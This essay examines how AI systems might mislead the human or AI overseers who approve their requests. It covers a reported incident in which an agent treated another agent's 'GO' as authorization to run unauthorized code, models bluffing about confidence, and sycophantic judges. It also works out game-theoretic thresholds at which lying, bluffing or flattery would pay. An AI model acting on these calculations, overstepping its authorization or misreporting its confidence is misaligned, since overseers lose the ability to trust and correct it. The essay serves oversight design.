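An AI overseer can read a long request in seconds, so checking it should take much less time than it would take an engineer, but the overseer may not check. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this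 as authorization and ran the unauthorized code.

The researchers tested six recent models on tasks in which another model, GPT-5, advised them. In the task most like the engineer's, the model had to choose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixed a security hole, while the others only appeared to fix it or created new holes. In the other tasks, the models looked for a safe download among dangerous websites or for the best deal among online listings that included a scam. The adviser knew the right answer and was instructed either to help or to mislead.

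Without advice, the models solved about 71 per cent of the tasks. Misleading advice lowered this by an average of 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. The drop was smallest for the program changes, at 26 points, although the models could read the code but not run it. There were only 24 tasks, four of them about websites, so the results for individual models and tasks are rough.

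The models could often tell good advice from bad. When asked to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, they gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54. They seem to have failed because they didn't evaluate the advice before acting on it. An effective check by an AI overseer may therefore require only one extra question.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a short warning that the advice might be manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, separates the recommended action from the adviser's words. One query identifies that action, a second rates it without access to the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. A formula then determines whether to follow the adviser. The table shows approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes they report.

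| Remedy | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, the models did about as well as they had with no adviser, largely because the harness protects them by ignoring the adviser. For a single decision, if trust in the adviser starts at 0.5 and the recommended action gets a positive rating v, trust becomes 0.5 + v²/4. When the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if this trust exceeds the model's own success rate. For a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, v must be at least 0.89, well above the average rating of 0.54 for helpful advice.

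An overseer who needs the system's expertise would lose more than it gained from that. But the second query is useful without the formula. A company could have one model extract the proposed change and another assess it without reading the system's case for it. Flattery and false credentials would then never reach the assessor, but neither would the system's good reasons, so the company would still need someone to read those.

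For program changes, the warning raised success by less than one point, while the harness raised it by 22.5 points. The earlier warnings to people reduced persuasion in conversations about politics, where a listener can resist just by being less impressed. But an overseer has to find something wrong with a bad program change to reject it.

### AI judges with two advocates

The results differ when an AI judge hears both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested 20 judges, made from models with different settings, on 15 appeal cases in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, each wrote arguments for both sides of the cases, so none should have won more than half the time if only the merits mattered.

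All 20 judges favoured the more skilful advocates. The stronger advocate in each pair won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest met the weakest, it won between 63 and 91 per cent of the time. Some of this advantage may be desirable, since a better advocate can raise a point that the judge would have missed. Giving advocates the arguments from the real case helped them a little, so content mattered to some extent.

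Other influences on the judges are harder to defend. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the result in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. Some judges also tended to favour the side that made more arguments, and others the side that made fewer.

GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade. Neither advocate had much effect on it, apparently because it couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and an opponent helps only if the judge can do that. When it heard only an argument against its original ruling, it changed its ruling 82 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any judge.

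The six judges based on large proprietary models changed their rulings in 7 to 19 per cent of the one-sided trials, compared with 29 to 93 per cent for the other 14. But when the conversation included its own earlier ruling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed that ruling in 55 or 66 per cent of trials, depending on its settings, up from 11 or 18 per cent. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, since the argument now came from a user who disagreed with the model. If the server system appeals against a rejection, a fresh copy of the overseer should probably hear the appeal.

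Human experts may also find legal arguments hard to judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, hardly more than chance. The cases were deliberately hard and had no agreed answer, and neither a human nor an AI judge could settle them by running a test.

### What makes a check cheap

The engineer can deter manipulation without checking every request. In the earlier illustration, the system gained from misleading her about an unsound change only if its chance of being caught was below 27.5 per cent. If a check always exposes a false claim, she therefore needs to check only 28 per cent of requests, as long as the system can't predict which ones. With 30 requests a day, that means eight or nine checks, which take less than 20 minutes in total if each takes two minutes, but her whole day if each takes an hour.

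Short evidence takes the overseer less time to check. She can verify a marked quotation or a single line in a log in seconds, while a long chain of reasoning gives her many places to look and may contain a flaw that even an opponent can't find. She can also ask for claims that a single observation could refute. If the system says that power cuts never cause lost orders, one order lost that way in a test proves it wrong.

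A successful test proves much less. Suppose one power cut in 20 would lose an order. Ten tests would miss the problem 60 per cent of the time, and she would need 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. An engineer who understands the database could need fewer tests, because she would know to cut the power while it is handling many orders. She would also see at once that a test at four in the morning is weak because few orders come in then.

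Careful tests take time, and a system that wants quick approval has a reason to rush the overseer. The company can give her time by holding risky changes until a test is finished. It can also require the system to attach a test that she can run with one command, at a time and under a load she chooses. This adds little work for a system that has already tested its change, but a system that invented its result would have to build the test after all, and running it could expose the invention.

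## How feedback and memory change the price

Even a careful engineer approves some changes based on claims she can't test beforehand, though later events may test them. If the server system told her that a power cut would lose no orders, and a power cut in March loses forty, she has a reason to doubt its next request. The one-shot cost formula put all such damage into a single number, L, which depends on how long she and the system will keep working together and on what she remembers.

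### The value of being believed

Suppose the system sends the engineer one request a day. While she trusts it, it can expect to gain 10 from each request, and once she has caught it manipulating her, it can expect nothing. Later requests count for less than today's, because the company may shut the system down before it gets to send them. Let δ be the weight of each day relative to the day before. If honest standing is worth v per day, losing it costs

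δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, the loss from exposure is 90. A manipulation that gains an extra 5 today is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 5/90, or about 5.6 per cent.

The threshold would be the same for a system that manipulated her every day until she caught it. It would collect 15 a day instead of 10, and with a 5.6 per cent daily risk of being caught, its expected total would be 100, the same as for permanent honesty.

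The table shows how the threshold moves when the circumstances change.

| Situation | Loss if exposed | Gaining 5 by manipulation pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by the next day | 90 | 5.6% |
| Exposure ten days later than that | 31 | 16% |
| Exposure 28 days later than that | 4.7 | Any chance, even certainty |
| Each day, an even chance of a new engineer with no record | 8.2 | 61% |
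| Ten engineers who share one record | 900 | 0.6% |
| Last request | 0 | Any chance, even certainty |

Each day of delay in discovering a lie multiplies the loss by 0.9, since the system keeps benefiting from trust until then. Delay also reduces the loss the system risks by manipulating further. Once it has told a lie that will probably come out, it has less standing to protect, and so less reason to be honest in the meantime.

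A system's reputation resets when a new engineer has no record of its past requests, or when the system is given a new name. A shared record increases what the system loses by misleading someone. If ten engineers each receive a request a day, and all of them stop trusting a system that misled one of them, the system loses ten times as much as it would if only that engineer stopped trusting it.

When the system makes its last request, it has no further use for its standing with the engineer. A request may be the last because the project is ending, or because the system is asking to make changes without review. If the engineer agrees to that, the system no longer needs her good opinion. High stakes can also make manipulation worthwhile at any time. In this example, a manipulation that gains 100 leaves the system ahead even if exposure is certain, because the system loses only 90 when exposed.

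All this assumes that the system's objective includes later approvals. The Old Bailey prosecutors collected their reward at the end of each trial, so for them δ was zero. A developer who trains a system on one approval at a time can't expect it to protect a reputation. Extending the objective over many approvals would give the system a reason to do so, but also more opportunities to manipulate, as Carroll and colleagues pointed out.

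Reputation can also break down if the engineer is certain that the system is indifferent to means. She won't believe its last request, so the system has no reputation to protect in the one before. She then won't believe that one either, and so on back to the first. Reputation can work if she is unsure of the system's motives, as in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985). In that paper, an adviser becomes credible by being consistently accurate and useful, but sometimes benefits from exploiting that credibility.

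A long future doesn't necessarily make complete honesty the best strategy, either. In the earlier example, where four in ten proposals are sound and a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong rejection, an honest system wins approval for 40 per cent of proposals. But the engineer would still follow its recommendations if slightly more than half of them were sound, so the system could recommend the four sound proposals and nearly four of the six unsound ones, winning approval for almost 80 per cent. She would gain almost nothing from its advice but have no reason to stop following it. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) analyses a patient sender who advises one receiver after another. Under certain conditions on what the receivers believe about his cost of lying, at best he does almost as well as a sender who could commit to such a mixture in advance.

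### Bad luck as an alibi

A bad result counts against the system only if the engineer doesn't put it down to bad luck, and the more she trusts the system, the more likely she is to blame luck. Suppose that half of all changes are sound, and that sound changes fail one time in five while unsound ones fail three times in five. An honest system recommends only the sound changes, and a manipulative one recommends them all. If the engineer is 90 per cent sure that the system is honest and a change it recommended fails, she should still be about 82 per cent sure. If she starts at 50 per cent, the same failure should bring her down to about 33 per cent.

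*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem. An AI agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user either pays the agent to do it or does it herself. She is unsure how honest and able the agent is, and she sees the result only if she delegates. Under the model's assumptions, fully honest reporting is never stable. If she took every report as honest, she would attribute every failure to bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

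How often the agent bluffs depends on how secure its reputation is. In the two-round version, with a user who delegates only after a high report, an agent whose reputation can survive one failure bluffs on every hard task, however much weight it gives the future. If one failure would end the user's trust but a success would not, the agent bluffs on every hard task only when today's fee outweighs the expected loss of the next one. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks, and bluffs more often the more the user trusts it. If the agent is more patient still, the user changes how often she forgives a failure, but the agent bluffs just as often.

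Arghal and colleagues then replaced the agent with a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. This was less bluffing than the theory predicts, apparently because the model underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. Its estimate was about 68 per cent, but she was certain to delegate. A system that predicted its overseer's decisions more accurately would presumably bluff more.

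The model did the same with real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances. When it claimed at least 90 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game but only 74 per cent when competing for fees. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the bluffing in the first test would eliminate 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71 per cent came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew the model's habits couldn't recover it. An engineer can subtract a constant exaggeration, as in the example based on Kartik's model, but she can't tell which of several identical high reports are bluffs.

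A made-up test is riskier for the system than an overconfident forecast, because the system can't blame bad luck when the test is missing from the logs.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how quickly people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. People first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last. The model was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to make false claims.

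Depending on the condition, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. With feedback, people saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Person's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
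|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had misled them. Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 48 and 38 per cent in Experiment 3 could be due to chance.

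Even with feedback, exposure only partly reduced the AI's influence. After four errors in a row, it still persuaded 61 per cent of the people who were unsure, when about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. The reputation calculation assumed that an exposed system loses everything. If it loses about a third of its expected gains, as the fall from 95 to 61 per cent suggests, the loss shrinks from 90 to about 32, and manipulating to gain 5 is worthwhile up to a 16 per cent chance of exposure. With the steeper fall from 67 to 21 per cent, that threshold would be about 8 per cent. Both falls came after four exposed errors, so the system would probably lose less after a single one.

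Even without feedback, people noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them, they accepted 81 per cent of its true answers and 48 per cent of its false ones. But those who had resisted false answers didn't become more wary of the AI. An engineer might likewise reject one suspicious claim and then trust the next request as much as before, unless something confirms her suspicion.

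Other evidence suggests that people can learn somewhat more than this. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, compliance with Claude's deceptive advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question over ten questions, while compliance with its truthful advice did not reliably fall. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. They may have followed it less because they knew more, but the same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for right answers and Jones and colleagues did not, so the quiz takers may have watched their adviser more closely.

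People also had trouble working out why an AI was wrong. At the end of Experiment 1, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated honest errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations. An engineer who mistakes manipulation for incompetence might ask for a more capable model, even though the problem is what the system is optimizing for.

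The experiments differed from an engineer's work. Participants in the first three were students at one American university, and those in the fourth were adults recruited online. Each had five short conversations about questions with known answers, all in a single session. An engineer may work with the same system for months, which could make her a better judge of it or a more complacent one. The feedback she gets would also rarely be so prompt and clear. For example, the orders might vanish six months after the change, and a failing disk might be an equally likely cause.

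### Human advisers with the same record

In Experiment 4, some participants acted as advisers and were randomly assigned answers to defend. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent. A record of being right helped the AI a great deal but did little or nothing for the human advisers.

The human advisers may have damaged their credibility by explaining right answers badly. They made false statements in 35 per cent of the conversations in which they defended the truth, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. One human adviser claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A human colleague who turns out to be right for bad reasons gets little credit, while an AI can support right and wrong answers equally fluently. This should make an AI's reputation more valuable to it than a person's, which gives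 the AI more to lose and also more to exploit.

### When the truth had an advantage

The AI's truth advantage, meaning how much more persuasive it was when it argued for the right answer, was larger among people who were surer of their own answer beforehand. Jones and colleagues pooled first and last conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those where the adviser's record would have distorted the comparison. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 per cent confident and about 17 points among people who were 90 per cent confident. The conspiracy-belief experiments recruited people who were unsure, which may be why they found no consistent truth advantage.

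Most of the advantage came from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent. Among people who started out wrong, the estimated chance of correcting them fell only from 83 to 77 per cent.

The advantage also required a conversation. In Experiment 3, some people saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer. Without feedback, false hints in the early rounds persuaded about as many people (32 per cent) as true ones (25 per cent). Questions may lead an adviser defending a false answer into contradictions that a bare assertion avoids, so an engineer should probably question the system instead of just reading its verdict.

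Some of the truth advantage may have come from models giving up on false positions. Across the experiments, the AI dropped its assigned position in 8 per cent of the conversations where that position was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Excluding these conversations, the overall truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, although the effect of people's confidence remained. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, and optimizing a system for approval would not reward giving up.

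Human advisers struggled more than the AI when arguing for false answers. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, humans succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a false answer. The AI succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time, and the gap between its two rates could be due to chance. Humans did worst, at 26 per cent, with false answers they had rejected at the start. Overseers who have learned from human colleagues that liars tend to argue badly may wrongly expect the same of an AI.

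An engineer can't assume that the answers they feel confident about are right. People were at least 90 per cent confident in 21 per cent of their initial answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, but many database changes are tricky too.

### What feedback leaves untouched

Flattery was more consistently associated with successful persuasion than any other tactic Jones and colleagues looked for in the AI's messages. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, the odds of persuading that person were about two and a half times as high, after adjusting for how the person had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered much less than GPT-4.5 but was still very persuasive.

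If flattery does work, better feedback could make it relatively more attractive to an indifferent system. Better feedback raises the penalty for false claims because later events can disprove them, as when a power cut disproves a claim about lost orders. The penalty for flattery stays roughly the same because no later event disproves a compliment.

People who enjoy hard thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition, resisted the AI somewhat better. In the first three experiments, the AI's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about the subject resisted no better than others, but only 3 per cent of these ratings were "advanced", so the experiments are weak evidence about real experts. The results suggest that a company should look for overseers who are willing to work through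 an argument as well as ones who know the field.

### An honest record can pay for a lie

Experiment 3 suggests that a long honest record does not make a system safe for an engineer to rely on, even when the engineer has good feedback. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. After four conversations in which it was right and feedback confirmed this, it talked 67 per cent of people out of a correct answer they had been about 95 per cent sure of. An adviser with an equally good record but no feedback to confirm it succeeded only 38 per cent of the time. Feedback seems to have made the honest adviser's first lie more effective.

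Suppose the server system could gain 200 from one unsound change, but a lie about it would certainly be exposed, whether or not it succeeds, and the system would then lose standing worth 90. With a 38 per cent chance of success, the lie has an expected gain of 76, which is less than the loss, but at 67 per cent the expected gain is 134, which is more. These rates come from students answering quiz questions, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A good record gives the system more to lose, which protects the engineer on ordinary requests. On an exceptional request, the same record can raise the expected gain from lying by more than it raises the loss.

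The system may not need to build up trust first. In Experiment 4, the AI won people over in 83 per cent of first conversations where they disagreed with it, before it had any track record. After four correct answers the figure was 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. A fairer comparison, in which the AI's answer was equally likely to be true both times, showed a rise from 74 to 90 per cent, but the researchers hadn't planned it. Trust in an AI seems to start high and fall when people see it fail, which may be one reason advance warnings help. A system that returned under a new name after a scandal would therefore probably regain most of the trust it had lost.

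An engineer can limit the damage by basing how much she checks on the stakes, whatever the system's record. The company can also reduce the gain from any single lie. If it divides the change worth 200 into ten stages worth 20 each, a lie that works 67 per cent of the time gains about 13 per stage on average. A 15 per cent chance of exposure is then enough to deter the lie while the system still has 90 to lose. This works only if the engineer sees each stage's results before the next request arrives.
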